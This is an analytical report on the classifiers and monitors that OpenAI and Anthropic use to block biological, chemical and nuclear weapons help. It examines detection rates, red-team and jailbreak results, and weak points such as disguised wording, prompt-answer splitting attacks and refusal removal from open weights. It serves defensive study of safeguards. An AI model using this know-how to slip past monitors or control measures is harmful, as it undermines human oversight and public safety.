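$$0.960 \times 0.838 \approx 0.804$$

The two-stage system would catch about 80% of dangerous answers, slightly fewer than the reasoning monitor would catch if it read everything. This is because an attacker needs to fool only one of the two stages. Adding a classifier to refusal training reduces misses, because an attacker then has to get past both.

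Assuming independence makes little difference to this result because the topic classifier misses so few answers. The combined rate would be 83.8% if the reasoning monitor would also have missed every answer that the topic classifier missed, and 79.8% if the two stages never missed the same answer.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the topic classifier catches 96% of *dangerous* biology. OpenAI measured that rate on representative traffic, where few people have a reason to hide their subject, but an attacker does. If disguised wording cut the topic classifier's detection rate to 80%, the combined rate would fall to about 67%, even if the reasoning monitor performed as well as before.

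But the product applies to a single check, and the system makes several in each turn. An attacker who needs many answers must also get through many turns. OpenAI's later figures give some idea of how much a second check adds.

### Finding the account behind the requests

Besides blocking answers, OpenAI scans conversations for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat. Software flags suspicious accounts, and reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, can ban them. The company also tries to detect banned users who return and people who use several accounts.

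OpenAI tried this process during its own red teaming of ChatGPT agent. For two days it sent the testers' traffic to its enforcement team, and every active tester ended up in the queue for human review and lost their account. This shows that the process can catch people who attack the system intensively for hours. It is weaker evidence that the process would catch someone who asks a few careful questions a week, since the testers had no reason to hide what they were doing.

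GPT-5, released in August 2025, made enforcement harder because it was the first model with the High label that OpenAI offered through its programming interface, or API. Developers use the API to build their own products, so one account may send requests from thousands of people whom OpenAI can't tell apart. OpenAI introduced a safety identifier, a field that developers can use to mark which end user each request comes from. OpenAI can then ban that person without cutting off the product's other users.

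The identifier is voluntary at first. OpenAI says it recommends the identifier to a developer after repeated requests for harmful biological information, and may withdraw access from one who refuses. If the system has flagged an end user, OpenAI may hold back the whole answer until the monitor has checked it. In other cases, the monitor may run while the model writes and interrupt it. Some business customers have contracts under which OpenAI stores none of their text. OpenAI still screens the model's answers to those customers for biological and chemical risks, but keeps no copies for later review.

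### GPT-5 and the limits of the early evidence

For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the monitor from ChatGPT agent without new testing and reprinted the earlier figures. A classifier that reads text can move to a new model without retraining, but its error rates may change because the new model writes different answers. GPT-5's new training favoured partial, safe answers over flat refusals. Such answers may fall closer to the line between general explanation and usable help, where the monitor had the most difficulty.

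OpenAI collected new attacks on GPT-5 and checked them against the monitor. It hired 19 people with doctorates in biological fields, who together spent about 380 hours over ten days looking for jailbreaks through the API. They filed 46 reports. Most contained some forbidden content, but OpenAI judged that only three had specific information of practical use for developing a weapon, and that the monitor would have blocked all three.

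A larger campaign on the platform of Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, produced 277 strong jailbreak reports from 28,367 attempts, or just under 1%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six types and reviewed ten of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI concluded that the other two were not real successes.

These results are better than the 83.8% from the hard test set, but they come from checking finished attacks against the monitor, so they don't measure what the same people would have achieved by changing their approach each time it blocked them. Testers who adapted did get through. AISI, which had inside information about the monitor, found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI responded that developing it would in practice have raised enough flags to get the account banned.

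OpenAI also listed some remaining risks. In ChatGPT agent, a user might glimpse forbidden content in a summary of the model's reasoning before the system blocked the final answer. Experts disagree about which biology content should be restricted, so some harmful content may be treated as allowed. A user might also gather harmless-looking pieces of information over many sessions and put them together.

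The company considered this last risk low because of an experiment with novices. Contractors with scientific training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on making biological agents, one with ordinary internet resources and one with ChatGPT agent as well. On the quiz about one biological agent, the average score was 50.5% with the model and 44.7% without it. On the quiz about the other, it was 36.9% with the model and 37.8% without it.

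OpenAI designed the experiment to detect only a large effect and found none, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. An hour-long quiz is also a poor test of whether someone can assemble an answer over weeks, which is how OpenAI expected an attacker to work.

### What changed by the GPT-6 series

OpenAI has kept the two stages in every version it has described since, but has changed the components. In April 2026, it reported that persistent attacks by experts could still get forbidden answers from GPT-5.5 itself, and that the reasoning monitor identified the most serious of these jailbreaks. OpenAI gave no detection rate or precision for biology with that release.

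OpenAI next changed its detection in July 2026 with GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. For Sol and Terra, it added probes, which it calls activation classifiers. One group of probes works as an extra topic classifier alongside an updated version of the old one. If either flags a text, the text goes to the reasoning monitor.

This reduces the main weakness of a cascade. If two topic classifiers each caught 96% of the relevant text and their misses were independent, together they would catch 99.8%. Disguised wording that gets past a classifier based on the text might also work less well against one based on the model's internal processing of that text. However, the reasoning monitor has to process more text.

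The other activation classifiers, which OpenAI uses in higher-risk cases, can pause an answer for a second check. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune these classifiers for each model, whereas it carried over the text-based monitor for GPT-5. Luna has only the text-based topic classifier.

OpenAI also expanded the topic stage to cover cyberattacks as well as biology and chemistry, and the reasoning monitor now blocks some dual-use laboratory help that the model's training would allow. Vetted life-science organisations can apply for an exemption from some of these restrictions, but they are still monitored and barred from the most dangerous help.

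For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published detection rates for the whole system, so the earlier multiplication is unnecessary. The system caught 87.7% of the concerning biology prompts in its test set, 89.7% of the concerning answers, and 94.8% overall. The test set contained borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from live traffic, conversations found by OpenAI's investigators, and artificial examples of behaviour not seen in live traffic. Experts in biology and cybersecurity validated the examples.

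OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but it presumably counts a conversation as caught if the system flags the prompt, the answer or both. If misses on prompts and answers were independent, the system would miss both only 1.3% of the time:

$$(1 - 0.877) \times (1 - 0.897) \approx 0.013$$

The actual miss rate was 5.2%, four times as high. Under that reading, a conversation that gets past the prompt check is considerably more likely than average to get past the answer check too. Checking both still helps, since each check alone misses more than 10%.

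The 80% and 94.8% figures come from different test sets, so the increase does not measure progress. In 2025 OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor partly on jailbreaks chosen because an earlier version had missed them, while the 2026 set was a broader mixture. OpenAI describes the new monitor only as comparable to the one in GPT-5.5, for which it had published no rates. It also did not report precision for GPT-5.6, so the system may have caught more simply because OpenAI lowered a threshold and accepted more false alarms.

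OpenAI thinks future models may help an expert create a new kind of biological threat, and it ran another early test for this danger. Red teamers attempted six stand-in tasks, and the system caught 93.5% of their key prompts. OpenAI has shared the scenarios behind the tasks with only a few trusted outsiders.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, kept this monitoring design. The larger change was in the chatbot's own training. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, with the production classifiers off, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. The comparison overstates Astra's advantage, because software had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. But it does show that GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal training stopped few attacks of this kind, so blocking them depended almost entirely on the monitor.

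OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary in high-risk situations, so that it gives only safe, limited answers to a wider range of dual-use questions. If account monitoring flags a user as risky, the company can therefore make the chatbot more cautious with that user instead of banning them. Two smaller models in the series, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, use the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

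SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra's safeguards on requests it had labelled harmful or harmless. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused more of the harmless ones, 4.7% compared with 1%. These figures cover the model and its safeguards together, so they don't show how much the monitor contributed.

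GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of the model with different safeguards, which shows more clearly what the classifiers contribute. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request, which suggests that the classifiers were making up for a gap in the model's training. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests even without the classifiers.

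This is good evidence for keeping the two protections separate, since one still worked when the other failed. But the result comes from a single set of requests, all of which the system was supposed to refuse, so a system that refused everything would have done equally well.

### Google, xAI and Meta

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which has a similar purpose to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model needs stronger protection. One of them concerns help with CBRN weapons. The probes that Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed for Gemini detect cyberattack requests. Their error rates can't be applied to biology, where the harmless requests that most resemble dangerous ones come from different users and are worded differently.

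xAI, which makes the Grok chatbots, describes filters for biology and chemistry in its model cards, the documents it publishes about each model. The filters screen what the user sends. A filter of this kind can stop a request before the chatbot spends any computation on an answer, but it has to reach its verdict without knowing what the answer would contain. OpenAI's system makes a further check on the answer, which helps when a harmless-looking prompt produces a harmful reply.

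Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so developers can run them on their own services. Meta can only recommend that these developers also run Llama Guard, a separate filter model with a category for indiscriminate weapons. They decide whether to use it and what to do when it flags something. OpenAI, by contrast, can apply its monitor to every conversation on its own service.

### Why a classifier does not travel with public weights

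A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. A company that keeps the weights private can put a classifier between the user and the model, because every request passes through its servers. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own machines, and the company never receives those conversations.

Including a classifier or probe in the download doesn't solve this, because the model works without it, so the user can leave it switched off.

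Developers also can't ban users of a downloaded model, because there are no accounts to ban and no record of earlier requests. OpenAI can retrain its monitor after someone reports a jailbreak and apply the update to all its users, but a developer can't update a copy that someone has already downloaded.

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so its effects remain when the weights are released. It offers limited protection, however, because users can remove the refusals with further training. The remaining safeguard is to limit what the model can do even after such training, and to test this before release, because a company can't recall weights once people have copied them.

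In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. It had filtered some harmful CBRN material out of their training data. To estimate what a determined attacker could achieve, it then trained a version of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and not to refuse. OpenAI reported that this version did not reach the High level.

OpenAI therefore justified releasing gpt-oss by the model's limited ability, rather than by detection as it had for ChatGPT agent. A developer with a more capable model could not make the same argument for publishing its weights. The argument for gpt-oss also depends on how closely OpenAI's attempt matched what a real attacker could do, including with better training methods developed after the release.

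Companies that host an open-weight model online can still put a classifier in front of it. OpenAI later published gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model that judges text against a policy the developer writes, and says its own reasoning monitor in GPT-5.6 is similar. A hosting company could use gpt-oss-safeguard to build its own two-stage system. That would protect the hosted service, but anyone it blocked could download the weights and run the model without the classifiers.

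## The nuclear classifier built with the US government, August 2025

A company writing its own classifier policy has to know which information is dangerous. For chemical weapons, Anthropic could start from the substances that a public treaty controls. But much of the important knowledge about nuclear weapons is secret, so a company's staff may be unable to tell whether their chatbot has revealed some of it. The subject is also dual-use, since the same physics underlies reactors and bombs.

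Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024. Anthropic believed nobody had used a leading AI model in such a setting before. After a year of testing, the two organisations started work on a classifier, which the company announced in August 2025 in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

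### Building it without sharing secrets or user data

The NNSA couldn't share everything a developer would normally want because it had to keep some of its knowledge classified. Anthropic also had to protect its users' conversations, so it couldn't simply send them to the agency's experts for labelling.

Anthropic describes a way around both restrictions. The NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build a classifier.

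Anthropic then used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. It ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and they repeated the process.

The list of indicators does the same job as the constitution in Anthropic's other classifiers, but a government agency wrote it. Anthropic published its constitution for chemical weapons, but its announcement of the nuclear classifier doesn't include the indicators, so outsiders can't judge whether they cover the right things.

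Anthropic also could not have deliberately built into the classifier any warning sign that the NNSA considered too sensitive to share. The agency's reviewers might have noticed any such gap when they checked the results, but they could have explained it only in terms that Anthropic's staff were allowed to hear.

### What the test figures imply

In preliminary testing on artificial conversations, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all the conversations correctly.

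Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) initially reported that the classifier had labelled 5.2% of harmless conversations as harmful. Axios later corrected the article to say that the 5.2% were harmful conversations that the classifier had labelled as harmless.

Anthropic did not publish the make-up of the test, but it follows from the results. With no false positives, every error was a miss. If π is the share of test items that were concerning, the misses made up 5.2% of π. They also made up 3.8% of all the items, because 96.2% of the labels were correct:

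$$0.052\,\pi = 0.038 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{0.038}{0.052} \approx 0.73$$

About 73% of the test items were therefore concerning (71% to 75%, allowing for rounding), but concerning nuclear conversations are very rare in live traffic.

The 96.2% accuracy depends on this mixture. If half the items had been concerning, the same classifier would have labelled 97.4% correctly. A program that labelled everything concerning would have been right 73% of the time on Anthropic's test. On live traffic, a program that labelled everything harmless would almost always be right but would detect nothing.

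The absence of false positives is also less informative than it sounds, because only about 27% of the items were harmless. If a classifier's true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no error on *n* harmless items is

$$(1-p)^n$$

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. By the rule of three, a result of no errors in *n* trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level.

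FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of artificial prompts at more than 300. It isn't clear that all of them were in the final round of testing, so the test sizes in this table are assumptions:

| Assumed number of test items | Harmless items, at 27% | Highest false-positive rate compatible with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54 | 5.6% |
| 300 | 81 | 3.7% |
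| 400 | 108 | 2.8% |

A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless nuclear conversations would still have a 44% chance of producing no false positives on the test's 81 harmless items. Showing that the false-positive rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless items.

The test was too small to support Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. It couldn't even rule out a false-positive rate of 1%, and concerning conversations are so rare that most flags would be false at that rate.

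Chance affects the detection rate less because most of the items were concerning. If the test had 300 items, the 95% confidence interval around the 94.8% rate would run from about 91% to 97%.

The test may not have resembled a real attempt to get help with a weapon. Anthropic says its artificial conversations were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and it reports no results for jailbreaks or disguised requests. OpenAI's reasoning monitor had a lower detection rate on a deliberately harder test, so the two rates don't show which system is better.

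Axios reported that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. The final test may therefore also have included prompts from earlier rounds that were used to develop the classifier, or very similar ones, which would make the published rates too favourable.

### What live use showed

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reports that the tool can block conversations, such as those about building nuclear reactors. Anthropic, however, describes a system that monitors conversations, and the NNSA designed the indicators to avoid flagging discussions of nuclear energy.

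Although the classifier produced no false positives in the test, it soon produced some in live use. Events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic doesn't say how many, or how many conversations were flagged in total, so outsiders can't calculate the false-positive rate or precision for live traffic.

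Such errors are hard to anticipate with artificial prompts, because the people writing them can't know what people will be talking about in a few months. The errors also come in bursts, so a false-positive rate measured in a quiet month could greatly underestimate the rate in a week when a nuclear crisis leads the news.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier flagged prompts from some of the company's own red teamers as potentially harmful. They were running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know that the company had deployed the classifier.

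This is useful evidence that the classifier works in the live service, on prompts not written to test it. But the prompts were openly concerning, and someone with a real weapons project would have reason to hide it. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the testers' prompts the classifier missed, so we can't calculate a detection rate from this episode.

The red teamers are the only example Anthropic gives of a correct detection in live traffic. It has not reported that the classifier caught anyone who wanted to build a nuclear weapon. Such people may be extremely rare among Claude's users, so the lack of reported cases doesn't show that the classifier fails. The classifier also screens only part of the traffic, so it can't detect harmful conversations in the rest, however accurate it is.

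### Reviewing flagged conversations together

To identify conversations about the Middle East that the classifier had wrongly flagged, Anthropic used hierarchical summarisation, in which a language model summarises individual conversations and then summarises the summaries. When the system reviewed several flagged conversations together, it correctly identified them as harmless discussions of current events.

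Anthropic had originally developed the method to monitor a version of Claude, released in October 2024, that could operate a computer. Some abuse of that ability cannot be detected from any single request. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

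The first step reduces each exchange, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user seemed to want, any real-world effects, and details such as the language used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a language model's input, so in the second step the model reads them together, usually for a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern of use.

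The report also assigns a harm level to the user's activity, which helps Anthropic decide what its staff should review. It cites the exchanges that support its conclusions. If a reviewer agrees that the report suggests a violation, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts.

The model has instructions to flag plainly harmful behaviour even if the list of known harms doesn't include it. In one case, the system flagged attempts to buy components and precursor chemicals for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. A classifier trained only on known harms might have missed these attempts.

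Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-step summaries with the original exchanges. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the exchange was harmful. These figures are for summaries of computer use, not nuclear weapons, and they don't measure the accuracy of the final verdicts on users. Sumers and colleagues measured the precision and detection rate of those verdicts against human judgment but did not publish the results.

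Anthropic doesn't explain how it grouped the nuclear conversations. A series of questions from one person about the week's events, or a sudden wave of similar questions from many people, would point to an interest in the news. A separate Anthropic system, described in *Clio* (2024), looks for patterns across many users by grouping conversations with similar meaning from different accounts. Anthropic has used it to find coordinated abuse that no single conversation would have revealed.

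A second step that reviews only flagged conversations can't recover any that the classifier missed, and it may wrongly dismiss some that the classifier caught. OpenAI's two-stage system has the same weakness. To find additional cases, the summaries have to include conversations that the classifier didn't flag, as they did in computer-use monitoring.

In February 2025 the team was already extending the method to CBRN weapons, to help specialists review patterns of use and better understand the threats.

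### Later results and adoption elsewhere

Anthropic said in August 2025 that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

There is no known public report of another company doing so, or of a later test of the classifier with new error rates. Either may have happened without being made public. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the Forum releases material on this subject only after expert review, because publication could itself be hazardous.

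The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026) does not mention the NNSA classifier. It reports on workshops the Forum held in 2025 with AI and nuclear security experts. Participants avoided the problem of secrecy by discussing how AI might help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility, rather than weapon design. The report mentions classifiers only as one possible safeguard, alongside removing certain information from models and limiting what is publicly available about nuclear sites.

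The Frontier Model Forum also gives a reason to expect less from a nuclear classifier than from a biological one. A malicious actor's main obstacle is obtaining suitable nuclear material, not learning dangerous facts, so it may be better to focus on securing the facilities that hold it. Much of the information that would help a thief or saboteur, such as a site's layout or supply chain, is also hard to recognise as nuclear knowledge, so a classifier designed to detect weapons development might not flag it.

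This argument is strongest for terrorists and criminals. A government that already has nuclear material may be held back more by a lack of knowledge, and a classifier for weapons development is better suited to that case. But a government can also draw on its own scientists, so it may need a chatbot less.

Anthropic's relations with the US government have since deteriorated. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, February 2026) reported that the administration had ordered all US agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Defense Department also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, September 2026) reported that the court had upheld the designation.

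Salem reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Department of Energy responded to the order by reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. What happened to the classifier is not publicly known. An order to stop using Anthropic's products would not by itself prevent the company from running a classifier it already has. Updating the classifier would be harder without the NNSA, whose staff can check new examples against classified knowledge.

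In July 2026, Anthropic was also advertising for its own analysts to work on preventing nuclear, chemical and biological harm, according to *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026).

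## Cheaper and more accurate designs, January 2026

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers took a lot of compute to run, and the one that checked answers had no access to the prompts. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a replacement in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first had one classifier check each answer together with its prompt. Then they added a second classifier, which used less compute, to decide which exchanges needed that full check. Finally, they used a probe for the first screening.

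### Reading the answer beside its prompt

In further red teaming of the 2025 design, attackers got past both classifiers by splitting the evidence between the prompt and the answer. Some broke the request into harmless-looking pieces that the chatbot put together in its answer, while others got answers that looked harmless without the prompt.

These attacks also made the chatbot less accurate. The team tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult but harmless science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

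An exchange classifier counters such attacks by scoring the answer in the context of the prompt. The team built one without special training by applying a classifier trained on prompts, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, to whole exchanges. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, which used a smaller model to check the answers.

The team then paid outside testers to attack both designs. Each tester looked for one method that would get the chatbot to answer eight CBRN questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the chatbot to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

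Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to develop, by the testers' estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

The two designs protected different chatbots, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier tests had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

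### Why a cascade costs less

To reduce computation, the team put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. The smaller classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the main classifier, which makes the decision. The team set the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its own red-teaming data.

The first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second. If running the second on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs

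$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

and the first stage accounts for 77% of that, which is also the share the study reports. Passing fewer cases to the second stage could therefore save little more. Any large saving had to come from a cheaper first stage.

The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. An updated main classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, cut the cost threefold by itself, so the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

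Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, and none worked on all eight questions. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How the probe scores text

Anthropic had already studied a less compute-intensive first stage in 2025. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported that simple probes, which add almost no computation, performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the chatbot.

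The probe in the 2026 system is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here *ψ* is the list of activations from every layer of the chatbot at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The sum *z* is called a logit. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, 3 to about 95%, and −3 to about 5%.

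A probe takes very little computation. The team estimates that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single sensitive word can produce a high score in a harmless text. In training, the team therefore averaged the logits over the latest *M* tokens:

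$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad M = 16$$

Suppose that one token has a logit of 12 and the other 15 have logits of −2. On its own, the first would give a probability of almost 100%. The average of all 16 logits is −1.1, which gives a probability of about 25%. A window of about 16 tokens worked best among the sizes the team tried.

In live use, the system keeps an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into the previous average. It therefore stores only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

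### Why the loss gives high scores more weight

Like the 2025 answer classifier, the probe has to score every token but learns from labels for the whole text. If training weighted every token equally, it would push the probe to raise its score on a harmless opening because some exchanges that start that way later become harmful.

The team's loss function avoids this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

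$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

The label *y* and the penalty BCE are the same as in the 2025 system. The weights *w*, called softmax weights, add up to 1. The temperature *τ*, which the team set to 1, controls how much more weight high scores get.

For example, in a hypothetical exchange with two positions, the probe gives the opening a logit of −3 and a later passage a logit of 2.

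| | Weight | Penalty if the exchange is harmful | Penalty if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.7% | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| Later passage | 99.3% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Total, softmax weights | | 0.15 | 2.11 |
| Total, equal weights | | 1.59 | 1.09 |

If the exchange is harmful, the low score on the opening adds almost nothing to the penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the high score later on is a false alarm and receives nearly the full penalty. This matches live use, where a single flag is enough to stop an answer. A harmful exchange with low scores throughout still produces a large penalty, because the weights always add up to 1.

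The team tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red teamers whose attacks were not in its training data. Averaging and softmax weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and using both reduced it further, to about 1.4%. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

At the same refusal rate on WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations, the probe stopped more attacks than the small first-stage classifier and almost as many as the one built from Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, though the study gives no figure for the increase.

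### Combining the probe with the external classifier

In the final system, the probe runs on every exchange while the chatbot writes. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives a logit of 3 and the classifier gives −4, the combined logit is −0.15, a probability of about 46%. A strongly negative score from the classifier can therefore outweigh a positive score from the probe. In OpenAI's cascade, by contrast, the second stage alone determines the outcome.

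Combining the scores helps if the two classifiers tend to miss different attacks. On the recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The combination let fewer attacks through than either classifier alone. The team chose the weights in this experiment using the same data it tested on, which favours the combination, but equal weights did nearly as well.

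Anthropic also says that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker has less control over a model's internal activations than over its output. The recorded attacks can't establish this, because the attackers were trying to beat other defences. Red teaming of the complete system is better evidence, because the participants could adapt to the probe. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 queries, they found one high-risk vulnerability, and nobody got the system to answer all eight questions.

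From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the team ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, a trial that records what a new system would do while the existing one remains in use. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which flagged about one in 110 of the cases it received, or 0.05% of all traffic.

The 5.5% also explains the saving in compute. The probe uses almost none, so the system uses about 0.055 on the scale above, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This matches the eightfold reduction the study reports.

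### The four systems compared

The last column of this table gives a 95% confidence interval for the true vulnerability rate, based on each count. These intervals are not from the study and were calculated assuming that discoveries are independent and occur at a constant rate (a Poisson distribution).

| System | Chatbot protected | Cost relative to the older design | Live traffic refused or flagged | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% range |
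|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system, with probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

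These figures cover only the safeguards' computation, so the 3.5% is not a share of the computation needed to run the chatbot. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% as much computation as Claude Opus 4.

In a shorter version of the study for the ICLR machine learning conference, Cunningham and colleagues present the cascade of two exchange classifiers as the production system and treat probes as an experiment. The 0.036% in that version's summary and the 0.05% in Anthropic's announcement therefore describe different systems.

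The reduction in cost is large and easy to explain. The improvement in robustness is less certain, because the ranges for the first and last systems overlap over most of their length. Overlapping ranges don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the two counts directly. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in these two systems, and the final system received 22% of the queries. If both were equally vulnerable, the chance that one or none of the 14 would fall in the final system is

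$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.15$$

A result this favourable to the new system would thus occur by luck about 15% of the time.

The evidence is stronger for exchange classifiers as a group. The three systems that use them had a total of eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate. If all the designs were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. The individual counts of two, five and one are too small to show whether any of the three systems is more robust than the others.

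These calculations also don't account for changes in the testing. Starting with the cascade, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading criteria, and increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks. These changes should have made serious vulnerabilities easier to find, which would count in favour of the later systems.

Another change may have had the opposite effect, lowering the vulnerability rate without any improvement in the system. Testers no longer used up credits with each query, so they had less reason to limit their queries and may have sent more for each discovery. A single skilled tester may also have made several of the discoveries, in which case the true ranges are wider than those in the table.

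The study also reports that the quickest successful attack on the final system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest on any other system. But only one attack on the final system succeeded, and the shortest of 13 attack times will usually be lower than a single attack time, even if the systems are equally hard to beat.

### What the 0.05% measures

In the study, the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, though Anthropic's announcement describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Nobody sorted the month's traffic into harmful and harmless, so neither the false-positive rate nor the precision is known.

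If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. As an average over all users, that is low.

But false alarms are not spread evenly across users. If 1% of queries concerned advanced biology or chemistry (an invented figure) and all the flags were on those queries, the system would flag 5% of them. Flags are likely to be concentrated this way to some extent, because the probe has a higher flag rate on harmless science. The study gives no separate rate for scientists' queries.

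The announcement also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. That calculation uses the 0.38% from the January 2025 paper:

$$1 - \frac{0.050}{0.38} \approx 0.87$$

The two figures measure different things, because the earlier one was a rise in refusals from classifiers for chemical weapons alone. A closer comparison is the 2026 study's own version of the older design, which covered all CBRN weapons and refused 0.073% of live traffic. The drop from that rate is about 32%.

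The final system has a higher flag rate than the two intermediate systems. In ten million queries, it would flag about 5,000, compared with about 3,600 for the earlier cascade. Anthropic accepted this increase in return for an eightfold reduction in compute.

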